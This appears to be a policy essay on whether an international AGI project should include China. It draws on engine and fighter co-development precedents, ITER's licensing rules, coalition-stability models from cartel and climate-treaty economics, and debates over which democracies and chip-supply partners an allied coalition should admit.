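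The US government refused GE an export licence in 1972 on security grounds. The following year Peter Flanigan, in *Revised Proposal for Export of the B–1 Bomber Engine to France*, told President Nixon that GE had offered, as a compromise, to export the core later than planned, take charge of assembling the engine and do the most sensitive testing in the United States. GE also offered the government a royalty of $20,000 per engine. The Defense Department still preferred an all-American engine. Nixon approved the licence on condition that France protected the technology and did not seek new European tariffs on American aircraft.

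*Approval of an International Jet Engine Cooperative Arrangement*, a set of White House papers circulated by James Connor (1976), describes the final terms of the deal between GE and Snecma. GE made the engine cores in the United States and supplied them as a "black box", without detailed design or production information, and Snecma provided the rest of the engine. GE wanted Snecma's money and a place in the European market, expected to learn little from the French, and was privately pleased that the U.S. government had denied them access to the core.

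Snecma gained a great deal anyway. It did half the development and production work on what CFM International's *Success Built On Commitment* calls the most successful line of commercial jet engines ever. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged Snecma's work as good as American manufacturers' but found that Snecma still lacked some of the most advanced technology for compressors, combustors and turbines, the three parts of the core. Snecma and French government laboratories were developing this technology themselves, and Snecma later designed a complete engine, the M88, for France's Rafale fighter.

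Sealing the core therefore seems to have worked, but only for a time. How much the partnership sped up Snecma's progress is unclear, because the company had been building military engines since the 1940s.

### A fighter and a dispute over who owed what

Japan was a less willing partner than Snecma. In 1985 its defence researchers announced that they could develop an advanced fighter, the FS-X, with foreign help only on the engine. American officials wanted Japan to buy an American aircraft, partly to keep Japanese and American forces compatible and partly to stop Japan from building an independent arms industry. The two governments compromised in 1987 on a modified American F-16, and Japan agreed to pay for and lead its development.

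Many members of Congress thought the United States was giving away its technology to Japan, an economic rival. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors, lists what the government released and what it kept. Countries that had built F-16s under earlier agreements had received information on how to produce, operate and maintain them. Japan would receive this information too, along with some design data and software. But it would not get the source code for the flight-control system, which keeps an otherwise unstable aircraft in the air, or any design or manufacturing data for the engine.

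The United States wanted technology in return. Japan had to hand over anything it derived from American data free of charge and offer the rest for sale, so the two governments had to agree on where each improvement came from. They classed five technologies, including the radar, as Japan's own. In December 1993 Japan claimed 12 more items, and the United States accepted only four. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995) reports that Japan withheld information on the others during the dispute.

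An AGI project with a similar rule would face worse disputes. An aircraft part can be traced through its drawings and supplier, but a training method may combine ideas from a dozen people. If a Chinese laboratory improved on something its staff had learned in the project, the members might never agree on whether the laboratory had to share the improvement with them.

American companies could also have learned more from Japan than they did. By 1995 the Defense Department and Lockheed, which made the F-16, had received thousands of Japanese technical documents. But GAO found little evidence that either had shared the documents with other companies, and some officials thought American engineers were too sceptical of technology from abroad. The main American benefit up to then was contracts worth more than $1 billion. Western members of a joint project that included China could likewise learn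 from Chinese researchers, but only if they assigned people to do it.

When the United States withheld its flight-control software, Japan decided to write its own rather than accept an American offer to have Lockheed develop the software in America with minimal Japanese participation. American officials doubted that Japan could do it, but the first prototype flew in October 1995. By then the FS-X was almost a new Japanese fighter, and Japan had gained the experience that American negotiators had hoped to deny it. *Troubled Partnership* (Lorell, 1995), a RAND history of the programme, concludes that American restrictions encouraged Japan to develop more of the aircraft itself.

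The Defense Department and GAO disagreed about how much of this Japan owed to American technology. The department thought the contribution was modest and said it had withheld the most sensitive technology from Japan. GAO replied that several experts believed Japan had learned things that would otherwise have taken it considerable time and money. Both could be true, since Japan started from tested F-16 data and the restrictions gave it a reason to develop more on its own.

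### Sharing results in a fusion project

ITER, a fusion experiment under construction in southern France, is more open than either of these projects. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They make many of its parts at home and ship them to the site, so their companies gain experience building them.

ITER's rules give members broad rights to the knowledge that other members bring to the project and to what they invent there. Members license this knowledge to each other irrevocably and free of charge for publicly funded fusion research. Other uses may need a commercial agreement. To make this work, ITER and its members must include terms on access, disclosure and use in their contracts with suppliers, according to ITER's *Intellectual property*.

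These rules mainly protect companies' commercial interests. In practice, they also leave some manufacturing skill unshared, because a factory can be licensed to use a magnet design without learning how to wind the magnet. But each member can use the results in its own fusion programme, and China is building a separate experimental reactor in Hefei. Members accept this because a fusion reactor would not give its first owner power over the others.

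The division of labour may slow the work. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER is nine years behind schedule, although its delays have many causes. An AGI project would also be harder to divide this way. Separate countries can make chips or run data centres, but the people who adjust a training run have to see how the code, data and hardware perform together.

### Which safety research rivals could share

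A project could instead limit a rival to research on safety. Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research would be least dangerous for rivals to do together, and they judge each by four risks:

- It could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general.
- It could improve the rival's capabilities more than one's own.
- It could reveal other sensitive information, for example about weapons or vulnerable infrastructure.
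- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, such as by hiding a flaw in shared software.

They apply these tests to verification mechanisms, shared protocols, research infrastructure and evaluations. They consider verification and protocols less challenging than the other two, but do not rank the four further.

Verification is a relatively safe area for rivals to work on together because it checks a claim that someone has already made. For example, a method for confirming how much compute a developer used in training probably would not help anyone train a better model. The two sides can also agree in advance on what an inspector may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over each other's territory, aircraft could carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. Developing these tools together also helps because each rival is more likely to trust a tool it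 helped build.

An inspector in a data centre might still learn about its security, and a partner could secretly design a verification tool to miss its own violations. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting accidents or deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Sharing them carries little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. But governments and companies may try to write their own interests into them.

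Shared infrastructure is riskier because the same computers and software that support safety research can also train more capable models. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, often require techniques to bring out the model's best performance, and a rival could use those techniques to improve its own systems. Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons may also reveal national secrets. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out cooperation in either area. Tests for false or biased answers, for instance, would reveal much less.

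Safety research can also make models more capable. For example, developers use human ratings to train models to behave as people want, and this has made the models more useful. Bucknall and colleagues consider only the risks of working together and leave the benefits for later research. Their assessment therefore supports starting with verification and protocols, but doesn't show that these would be enough to make anyone safe.

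### Four kinds of membership

| Design | What the member would learn | What it would lack | What it could do after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full participation | Methods, data recipes, failed experiments and the skill to use them, and perhaps the weights | Very little | Build a comparable model, if it had enough compute |
| Split work packages | Its own part in depth, and how that part connects to the others | Most of the methods behind the other parts | Continue with its own part and try to develop the rest, as Snecma did |
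| Use of the model without weights | What the model can do, and anything useful in its answers | A direct view of how the project trained it | Keep the answers, but lose the model |
| Safety research only | How to test, monitor and verify AI systems | Most training methods | Make its own models safer, and perhaps somewhat more capable |

Letting a member use the model without giving it the weights is similar to GE's black box, but would protect the technology much less well. By definition, an AGI could do nearly all the work of an AI researcher, so a member could use it to help build its own AGI, while a jet engine offers no such help in building another. The member could also train another model on the AGI's answers, a technique called distillation. The project could record how members used the model and block requests for help with AI development, but it would have to distinguish those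 requests from ordinary programming or science, and a member might resent having its rivals read its questions.

### Would a restricted member stop its own programme?

A member that learned nothing important would depend on its rivals for AGI, so it would probably keep its own laboratories running, much as China kept developing BeiDou after joining Galileo. The race would then continue even though the project had protected its secrets.

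Snecma accepted a sealed core, but it was a small company that wanted to grow, and it received half the business in return. American officials did not expect a stronger company to accept the same terms. In 1976 Pratt & Whitney, GE's main American competitor, asked to develop the JT-10D engine with Britain's Rolls-Royce and two smaller partners from Germany and Italy. According to Connor's papers, Rolls-Royce, one of the world's three leading engine makers, would have rejected a subordinate role. President Ford let Rolls-Royce, but not the two smaller partners, help develop the core. In this respect China is much more like Rolls-Royce than Snecma.

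China might still accept less knowledge if it received enough of something else, such as revenue, proof that the United States had stopped training elsewhere, or a veto over the project's most dangerous steps. But to use a veto well, Chinese officials would need experts who understood the project's training plans and test results, so even a member that joined only to oversee the work would have to learn quite a lot about it.

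The JT-10D papers also contain a reply to the objection. Partners who are nearly equal have little to teach each other, so their project can be open without giving much away. NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, which reviewed the proposal, thought both companies would learn from it. On this view, if Chinese developers are only a few months behind, full participation could teach them only what they would soon have discovered anyway.

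Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that China would join, catch up completely and then leave. If it started six months behind, the other members would lose 1.2 months of their lead on average. If it started two years behind, they would lose 4.8 months. The smaller loss might be worth accepting for a good chance of ending the race. But these averages don't show the worst case, in which China catches up completely and leaves just before anyone reaches AGI.

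The gap at the time of joining also doesn't capture everything China would learn, because it leaves out what the project discovers afterwards. Experts sent by the Pentagon to compare the two engine companies saw little risk in the basic JT-10D, but warned that if the partners added more advanced technology, most of it would flow from Pratt & Whitney to Rolls-Royce. Ford therefore required separate approval for advanced versions of the engine and for a list of technologies the companies called their "Crown Jewels". This approach was never fully tested, because Rolls-Royce left the venture in 1977.

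An AGI project could set a similar baseline, sharing everything up to an agreed level and deciding case by case on anything newer. But an AI baseline might be out of date within a year, whereas an engine design stays in production for decades. The members would have to keep revisiting what China could see, and each refusal would give China another reason to rebuild its own programme.

A small gap also weakens China's motive for joining. If its developers could soon match the project alone, access to its know-how would be little reason to give up their independence. If they were far behind, the know-how would be worth more to them, but the other members would also lose more if China learned it and then left.

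## Which coalitions hold together: the theory of clubs applied to AGI

A joint AGI project could include China only if China wanted to join and the other members wanted it there. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1980s, first with companies that fix prices and later with countries that cut pollution. They look for stable coalitions, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

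### Two tests of stability

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry of identical companies, some of which form a cartel. The cartel sells less in order to raise the price, while the companies outside it sell as much as they like at the higher price. Let M(k) be what each member earns when the cartel has k members, and O(k) what each outsider earns. The cartel is stable if

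M(k) ≥ O(k − 1) and O(k) ≥ M(k + 1).

The left-hand condition, internal stability, requires that a member earn at least as much as it would if it left and the cartel shrank to k − 1 members. The right-hand condition, external stability, requires that an outsider earn at least as much as it would if it joined and the cartel grew to k + 1.

Outsiders always earn more than members in this model, so every company would like the others to form the cartel. Some still stay in, because the price would fall if they left. In one of d'Aspremont and colleagues' examples, only a cartel of three is stable, provided the industry has at least four companies. These are the profits for an industry of ten, scaled so that each company would earn 125 without a cartel:

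| Companies in the cartel | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 126.3 | 127.5 |
| 3 | 127.9 | 130.8 |
| 4 | 130.2 | 135.6 |

A member of the three-company cartel would see its earnings fall from 127.9 to 127.5 if it left, and an outsider's would fall from 130.8 to 130.2 if it joined.

Economists still use these tests for treaties, because no world authority can force a country to join one, as *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) explains. The most important factor is how much one member's departure affects everyone else. In a large industry, one firm's departure may hardly affect the price, but if the United States or China left a joint AGI project, the race would start again.

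### Why climate agreements stay small

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applies this kind of reasoning to pollution, using two models, one of them a game that countries repeat indefinitely. In both models, when many countries share the resource, an agreement can achieve little more than the countries would achieve separately.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, gives a simple version of the problem. Suppose there are ten identical countries and each tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage, spread equally among them. A country that considers only its own share of the damage will spend up to $2.50 to avoid emitting a tonne. Two countries acting together will spend up to $5, and all ten together will spend up to $25. But as the coalition grows, each member has to spend more, and a country that leaves saves most of that money while still benefiting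 from the others' efforts, so only coalitions of two or three are stable. If the ten countries form pairs, they spend up to $5 a tonne, a fifth of what would be best for the group.

Few countries can build frontier AI, so an agreement between them would not face Barrett's problem of large numbers. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) likewise argues that AI laboratories can more easily find partners and notice violations when there are only a few of them, although they still have to negotiate and verify each deal.

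Free-riding could still be a problem for a treaty that halts AGI development. A country outside the treaty would benefit from the others' restraint and could use the time to catch up. Fear of disaster might not be enough to make it join. In the climate model of *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), the threat of passing a tipping point makes countries more inclined to free-ride and leads to smaller coalitions. The comparison with AGI is imperfect because a single developer might be able to cause a disaster. A country that kept training while others stopped would then be creating much of the danger it faced, whereas most countries add only a little to global warming.

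### A club with a penalty for staying out

Nordhaus's solution is a climate club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a tonne, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, however much pollution went into making them. He designed the tariff this way because its purpose is to make countries join.

He estimates that with a carbon price of $25, no tariff, and the other rich countries already members, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining, mostly from the tariffs it collects on the remaining outsiders.

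Nordhaus simulated 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff for 15 countries and regions. Some of the results were:

| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff on outsiders | Members, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | 2.9 on average, with no stable membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | 3.9 on average, with no stable membership |

The club works less well as the carbon price rises, because membership becomes more expensive while the tariff stays the same, so many countries prefer to pay the tariff. In an AGI project, the equivalent of the carbon price is the requirement to give up frontier training outside the project. Most countries would lose almost nothing by agreeing to this, and a small penalty might persuade them, but China would lose a great deal.

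The model also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus wants governments to change trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, and he warns that his plan could damage the world trading system. Retaliation would reduce the members' gains from the tariff and might make membership a net loss. Barrett (2008) had already cautioned, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, that strong trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy.

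Penalties are more credible when they benefit the countries that impose them. In Nordhaus's model, a small tariff on outsiders benefits members by improving the terms on which they trade. An AGI coalition would be more likely to withhold advanced chips than to impose tariffs, but withholding chips costs the sellers money and gives outsiders a reason to make their own.

*Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* compares penalties for outsiders with incentives inside the coalition. Both produce coalitions of similar size, but penalties cut emissions more, while incentives leave countries better off overall. Incentives might be preferable for an AGI project that needed China's willing cooperation, even if a penalty could achieve the same membership.

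### When outsiders lose

Countries outside a climate agreement enjoy cleaner air that others have paid for. An AGI project could also help outsiders, for example by discovering medicines or publishing safety research. But if the project gave its members military or economic dominance, outsiders would be worse off than without it.

Yi (1996), in *Endogenous formation of customs unions under imperfect competition*, studied customs unions, whose members drop tariffs on each other's goods. This makes the members better off together but harms the countries outside, which then have a reason to join. If the union must admit any country that applies, it grows until it includes every country. If existing members must agree to each new entry, they may stop admitting countries while outsiders still want to join, because part of their advantage comes from keeping others out.

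In 1997 Yi extended this reasoning to coalitions in general. When a coalition harms outsiders, open membership tends to produce a coalition of everyone, while requiring consent to join tends to produce smaller ones. When a coalition benefits outsiders, a coalition of everyone is unlikely even with open membership, because countries would rather free-ride.

Finus and Rundshagen (2009), in *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, found that when outsiders gain from an agreement, it is easier to sustain if members control entry, and easier still if forming a coalition requires wider agreement. This is presumably because stricter rules leave countries fewer ways to abandon one agreement for another. But *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, which considers companies whose discoveries leak to competitors, finds that a coalition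 of all of them seldom forms, whether or not joining requires consent.

The three doctrines about advanced AI therefore lead to different coalitions. If AGI brings dominance, outsiders will want to join and the members will have to decide whether to let them. If it mainly brings cheap goods and useful discoveries, some outsiders will be content to buy the results. If uncontrolled AGI could kill everyone, staying out of a project won't protect a country if the project fails, but a country might still free-ride on an agreement to stop.

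### The United States, its allies and China

Most formal models of the AGI race have only two players. For example, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race as a series of games between the United States and China. A model needs at least three players to compare an allied project with one that includes rival states.

Suppose the players are the United States, a group of its allies that acts as one, and China. Each player's score is its gain or loss compared with having no coalition at all. The numbers are invented to show how the choices interact:

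- If the United States and its allies belong to the same coalition, pooling their resources is worth 2 to the United States and 3 to the allies.
- If the United States and China belong to the same coalition, the race ends, which is worth 2 to all three players.
- Leakage of know-how costs the United States and the allies 3 each if they are in a coalition with China, and is worth 3 to China.
- Joining any coalition costs China 8, because it must give up its own programme.
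- A player facing a coalition of the other two loses 4, of which 2 is the harm from a stronger competitor and 2 is a deliberate penalty.

| Coalition | United States | Allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| United States and allies | 2 | 3 | −4 |
| United States and China | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Allies and China | −4 | −3 | −5 |
| All three | 1 | 2 | −3 |

The United States and its allies gain by joining together, and neither would then leave. China would like to join them, because doing so would raise its score from −4 to −3. If membership is open, China joins, and the coalition of all three is stable because any player that left alone would do worse. But if entry requires consent, the United States and its allies refuse, because admitting China would lower the United States' score from 2 to 1 and its allies' score from 3 to 2.

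A coalition of all three that had already formed would still pass d'Aspremont and colleagues' tests. It would fail a stricter test that Nordhaus uses, under which no group can gain by acting together, because the United States and its allies could leave together and form a coalition without China. An inclusive project might therefore need rules against members leaving as a group to start a smaller one.

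The next table changes one number at a time and applies Nordhaus's stricter test where entry requires consent.

| Change | Scores if all three join (US, allies, China) | China's score outside | Stable with open membership | Stable with consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, −3 | −4 | All three | US and allies |
| Penalty falls from 2 to 0 | 1, 2, −3 | −2 | US and allies | US and allies |
| Penalty rises from 2 to 5 | 1, 2, −3 | −7 | All three | US and allies |
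| Leakage falls from 3 to 1 | 3, 4, −5 | −4 | US and allies | US and allies |
| Gain from ending the race rises from 2 to 4 | 3, 4, −1 | −4 | All three | All three |

The penalty affects only China's willingness to join. A higher penalty makes China more eager but doesn't persuade the founders to admit it, so under a consent rule China only ends up worse off. Without the penalty, China would decline an invitation. Generous benefits for outsiders would work like a smaller penalty, easing resentment but also weakening the reason to join.

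Retaliation makes the penalty even less useful. Suppose China responded with measures that lowered the scores of the United States and its allies in an allied coalition by 2 each, to 0 and 1. They would then rather admit China and get 1 and 2. But they would do even better by dropping the penalty, which would restore their scores to 2 and 3 if China then stopped retaliating. Chinese leaders who understood this would have reason to doubt that the penalty would last, which is Barrett's worry about credibility.

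Reducing leakage makes the founders willing to admit China, but it also removes much of what China hoped to gain, so China stays out. Only a larger gain from ending the race persuades both sides. If G is this gain, L the leakage and X what China loses by being left outside, the founders admit China when

G > L,

and China accepts when

G + L + X > 8.

A higher G helps meet both conditions, while a higher L helps meet one and makes the other harder to meet. The most promising way to make an inclusive project stable is therefore to convince both sides that the race itself is dangerous, if it is. MIRI's *The Coalition* compares its proposed halt to military coalitions that rivals have formed against a common enemy, as Britain and the Soviet Union did against Germany in 1941. That alliance broke down soon after Germany's defeat, and an AI coalition might also weaken once its members thought the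 danger had passed.

Even when everyone agrees to the inclusive project, China's score is −1. It would prefer no coalition at all, but it joins because being left out would be worse. The project could be stable without the loyalty of Chinese leaders, who would keep looking for a way to change the terms.

### A prize the winner could keep

The example assumes that members receive the scores in the table. In a real project, members would have to share what AGI produced, and the winner might refuse.

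*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes what it calls a "suicide region", in which countries race even though they expect to lose by it. The formulas in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* show how this can happen. Let V be the value of AGI if it is safe, π the chance that it is, D the loss everyone suffers if it isn't, I the leader's cost of building it, and S the share of the value that goes to the follower. Then

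leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D.

Suppose V and D are both 100, π is 0.5 and I is 10. If the winner keeps everything (S = 0), the leader can expect −10 and the follower −50. Both would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather lead than follow. If the follower is sure to get 40% of the value, leading and following are both worth −30, so neither has a reason to hurry. But their combined expected loss is still 60, so sharing makes AGI safer only if they use the extra time to raise π.

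*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave such payoffs unchanged. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic because in their model the threat of a future race can give developers a reason to hold back now. That threat works only while a cheated developer can still race, so it would fail once one side had AGI and could keep the other from building it.

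*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why timing matters. Before anyone knows who will win, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. They could promise to share and to respect each other's sovereignty, but once superintelligence exists, the winner would have no reason to keep the promise. The members would have to bind the winner in advance, for example by dividing control of the data centres between them. Nobody has shown that such arrangements would hold against a member with a superintelligent system.

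Members could also keep arguing over the shares. Nordhaus imagines three countries dividing a gain of 300 by majority vote. They might begin with 100 each, but two of them could then vote themselves 110 and leave the third with 80. The third could then make one of them a better offer, and the bargaining could continue indefinitely. Nordhaus avoids the problem by ruling out payments between countries. An inclusive AGI project could not easily rule them out, because China would expect something in return for giving up its programme.

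Requiring unanimity would stop a majority from rewriting the deal. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires consensus for new decisions by its Executive Council. Its technical body can act quickly, but any council member can veto its actions. In a joint project, the same rule would protect China from being outvoted but also let it block a decision that others considered urgent.

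### Companies, secrecy and force

The three-player example treats each government as a single decision-maker, but private companies would do much of the work and have their own interests. *GPS-Bench* (2026) simulates the dispute over advanced chips using software agents that represent governments, chipmakers, AI laboratories and other groups, each with a documented record of past positions. Political actors mostly wanted wider export controls. Chipmakers and laboratories in both the United States and China preferred narrower ones, as did the European Union and India.

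When the agents could commit to joint projects, they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese members. They funded two rival groups, and countries that could have joined either one joined the Western group. *GPS-Bench* attributes this split to the agents' preferences, not to an inability to bargain across it. The result fits an allied coalition better than an inclusive one, but it is weak evidence about which coalitions would be stable, since agents built from past positions are likely to repeat them.

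A country could join a project while secretly keeping its own programme. If China did this in the inclusive project in the example, it would avoid the loss of 8 and still gain know-how worth 3. The race would continue, so nobody would get the 2 for ending it. China's score would rise from −3 to 3, while those of the United States and its allies would fall to −1 and 0. The United States could cheat too, and the fear of being cheated would make both sides reluctant to join.

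Countries are more tempted to break an agreement when the first to do so could build a large lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares types of agreement on this basis. It acknowledges that a country could leave a verification-based agreement quite suddenly, but argues that such an agreement would probably be more stable because it would keep any country from getting far ahead before leaving. A joint laboratory may give its members more reason to leave if they can take the weights and a team of trained researchers with them.

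Finally, an outsider in the models can choose only whether to join, but a real one might also be able to attack. If China could sabotage an allied project at little risk, costing the United States and its allies 2 each whether or not they imposed a penalty, their scores would fall to 0 and 1. They would then prefer to admit China, so long as membership ended the sabotage. They could also respond to the threat by spending more on defending the project or by striking first, but the theory, which economists developed for cartels and clean air, includes neither option.

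## Where to draw the line around an allied coalition

The three-player example treated America's allies as a single player, but the founders of a real coalition would have to choose which countries to admit. MacAskill's list of nine founders combines two criteria. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply things chipmakers can't easily do without. All nine are democracies, but so are dozens of countries he leaves out, including France, India and Taiwan.

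### Five criteria that pull in different directions

A rule that admitted every democracy would produce a large group with very unequal abilities, from France to Costa Rica. Someone would also have to decide which countries qualify. India holds competitive elections with the largest electorate in the world, but Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, has classed it as only "partly free" since 2021. The rule would also be a problem for founders who want China to join later, because China would have to change its political system to qualify, whereas it could accept inspections or guard secrets better without doing so.

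Limiting membership to countries that already share intelligence would give a much shorter list. The five English-speaking countries in MacAskill's group, known as the Five Eyes, have exchanged intercepted communications for decades, so they already have vetted staff, secure networks and common rules for handling secrets. But this criterion excludes every country that MacAskill chose for its place in the chip supply chain. Governments that share intelligence also may not share a powerful technology. In 1946, the year the United States and Britain signed the agreement behind the Five Eyes, Congress passed a law that ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, even though British scientists had helped to build the atomic bomb.

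MacAskill includes chip suppliers because they have what he calls hard power. A government that can stop sales of an essential machine can put pressure on the United States. On a narrow reading, this criterion admits the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Taiwan. A broader reading has no obvious limit, because chips also depend on raw materials. A coalition that invited every country it depended on would have to invite China, which the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists with Chile, Peru, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa among the main places that mine or refine these materials.

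Choosing members for their compute and money would favour rich countries with electricity to spare, such as Norway and the Gulf monarchies. This conflicts most directly with choosing members because they are democracies. MacAskill would give countries votes in proportion to the shares they buy, so a Gulf monarchy that joined could buy more votes than a poor democracy.

Finally, the founders could ask whether a country can keep chips, weights and know-how away from a rival. A well-run autocracy might do this better than a disorganised democracy. Trading hubs find it harder, because so many goods and foreign companies pass through them. A rival's companies can also rent chips abroad without importing any. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department published a rule to stop companies based in China from using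 advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. A country with many data centres and many foreign customers could therefore contribute a lot to a coalition and also be one of its weakest points.

### Would democracies govern AGI better?

MacAskill prefers democracies because of what the members would have to decide. Under Forethought's draft treaty, they would set limits on the "model spec", the document that describes how an AI should behave, and decide when to deploy a model. He expects the project to build superintelligence eventually, so these decisions could shape the world for a very long time. Nobody can be sure today which values deserve that influence, so it would help if the people in charge could notice their mistakes, hear objections and bargain with those who disagree. Democracies have opposition parties, elections and a free press for these purposes, and authoritarian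 governments usually restrict all three.

This supports government by a democracy, but one democracy could still fall under the control of a would-be autocrat. MacAskill responds that the median leader of a group is much less likely to want autocratic power than a single leader picked at random. Suppose each of nine leaders has a 10% chance of wanting it, independently of the others. If one of them controls the project, there is a 10% chance that the person in control wants autocratic power. The chance that a majority of the nine want it is less than one in 1,000.

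The calculation depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that each leader has one vote. MacAskill's plan gives the United States a majority on ordinary decisions, where the risk would still be 10%. The other founders' agreement would be necessary only for major decisions, such as changes to the limits on the model spec. The second assumption is that the leaders' ambitions are independent. Political movements spread between countries, and a crisis that tempts one government to seize emergency powers may tempt others at the same time.

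Critics can also object that the project would be deciding for all of humanity and so needs wider consent. MacAskill concedes that his founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to a single nation making all the decisions. The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of the world's population. Their governments answer to their own voters, but a Nigerian cannot vote out the German government. If people deserve a say in decisions that greatly affect them, as many defenders of democracy believe, nine democracies have no more right than anyone else to decide for the other 91%. A vote of all the world's governments would not fully solve this, because many of them do not represent their own people.

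Democracies can also become less democratic after they join. MacAskill's interim arrangements could last until 2045, long enough for this to happen to several members. The European Union had this problem when Hungary's government weakened the courts and independent media in the 2010s. The EU could suspend Hungary's vote only if all the other members agreed that Hungary had seriously breached their common values, and Poland's government promised to object. An AGI project might have to act much faster, against a member that hosts some of the project's data centres.

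Leaving out China, which has about one in six of the world's people, is a choice about whose values count. Tseng quotes Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, objecting to "drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings" in AI. A defender of the democratic coalition can rightly reply that a seat for the Chinese Communist Party would not give its critics a voice, but without a seat nobody in the project would speak for Chinese citizens, even on questions where they and their government agree.

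Much of MacAskill's case holds despite these objections. They do not show that an authoritarian government would use its vote well, and giving such governments control over an AI's values would be an obvious risk. But his argument is mainly about who should vote on those values, and it gives much less reason to refuse a country's money, chips or help with inspections. Rules that apply whoever the members are could also provide some protection. Forethought's draft, for example, includes a rule that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person.

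### Two lists of America's partners

The United States has recently drawn up two lists of partners for purposes less demanding than building AGI together. The first was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to control exports of advanced chips. The rule sorted the world into three tiers. The top tier, where buyers could obtain chips with few restrictions, consisted of Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy almost nothing. Most other countries faced national limits, although companies that met security conditions could apply to exceed them.

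All 18 favoured partners were democracies, and they included every founder on MacAskill's list except the United States. But being a democracy was not enough to qualify, since Poland, a member of both NATO and the EU, was in the middle tier with the United Arab Emirates. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its requirements would have taken effect.

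Seven months later, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs to AI. The first seven countries to sign its declaration were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), it had 25 signatories by August 2026. By November, 26 countries and the EU had signed.

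At least three of the 26 countries in Pax Silica are not democracies. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan as members, and Freedom House rates all three "not free". Singapore holds elections, but the same party has governed since 1959, and many political scientists would count it as a fourth. El Salvador, which abolished presidential term limits in 2025, is a plausible fifth. Yet *Pax Silica could boost Taiwan-Philippines tech ties, Taiwan trade chief says* (2026) reports that the head of Taiwan's trade promotion body described the group in September as an alliance of "like-minded, democratic countries".

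The table compares how some possible members fare under three of the criteria and where the two lists put them.

| | Democracy | Five Eyes | Key supplier for chipmaking | Top tier of the Diffusion Rule | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Has not signed |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Observer |
| Netherlands | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| France | Yes | No | No | Yes | Only through the EU |
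| Taiwan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Takes part without signing |
| India | Yes, with reservations | No | No | No | Signed |
| Singapore | Disputed | No | No | No | Signed |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | No | No | Signed |

Only ten of the Diffusion Rule's 18 favoured partners have signed the Pax Silica declaration themselves, while 15 of its signatories were in the rule's middle tier. The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. A government deciding who may buy chips freely has to worry about where the chips will end up, whereas a coalition that secures supplies wants anyone with something to supply. Experts cited by Fortune (2025) thought that, among the first members, Japan and South Korea offered chip factories, Australia offered minerals, Britain offered standards-setting and intelligence links, and Israel offered defence technology. Later members fit the same pattern.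 According to GovCon Exec's *Norway Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative*, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said Norway was valuable for its minerals and its sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest.

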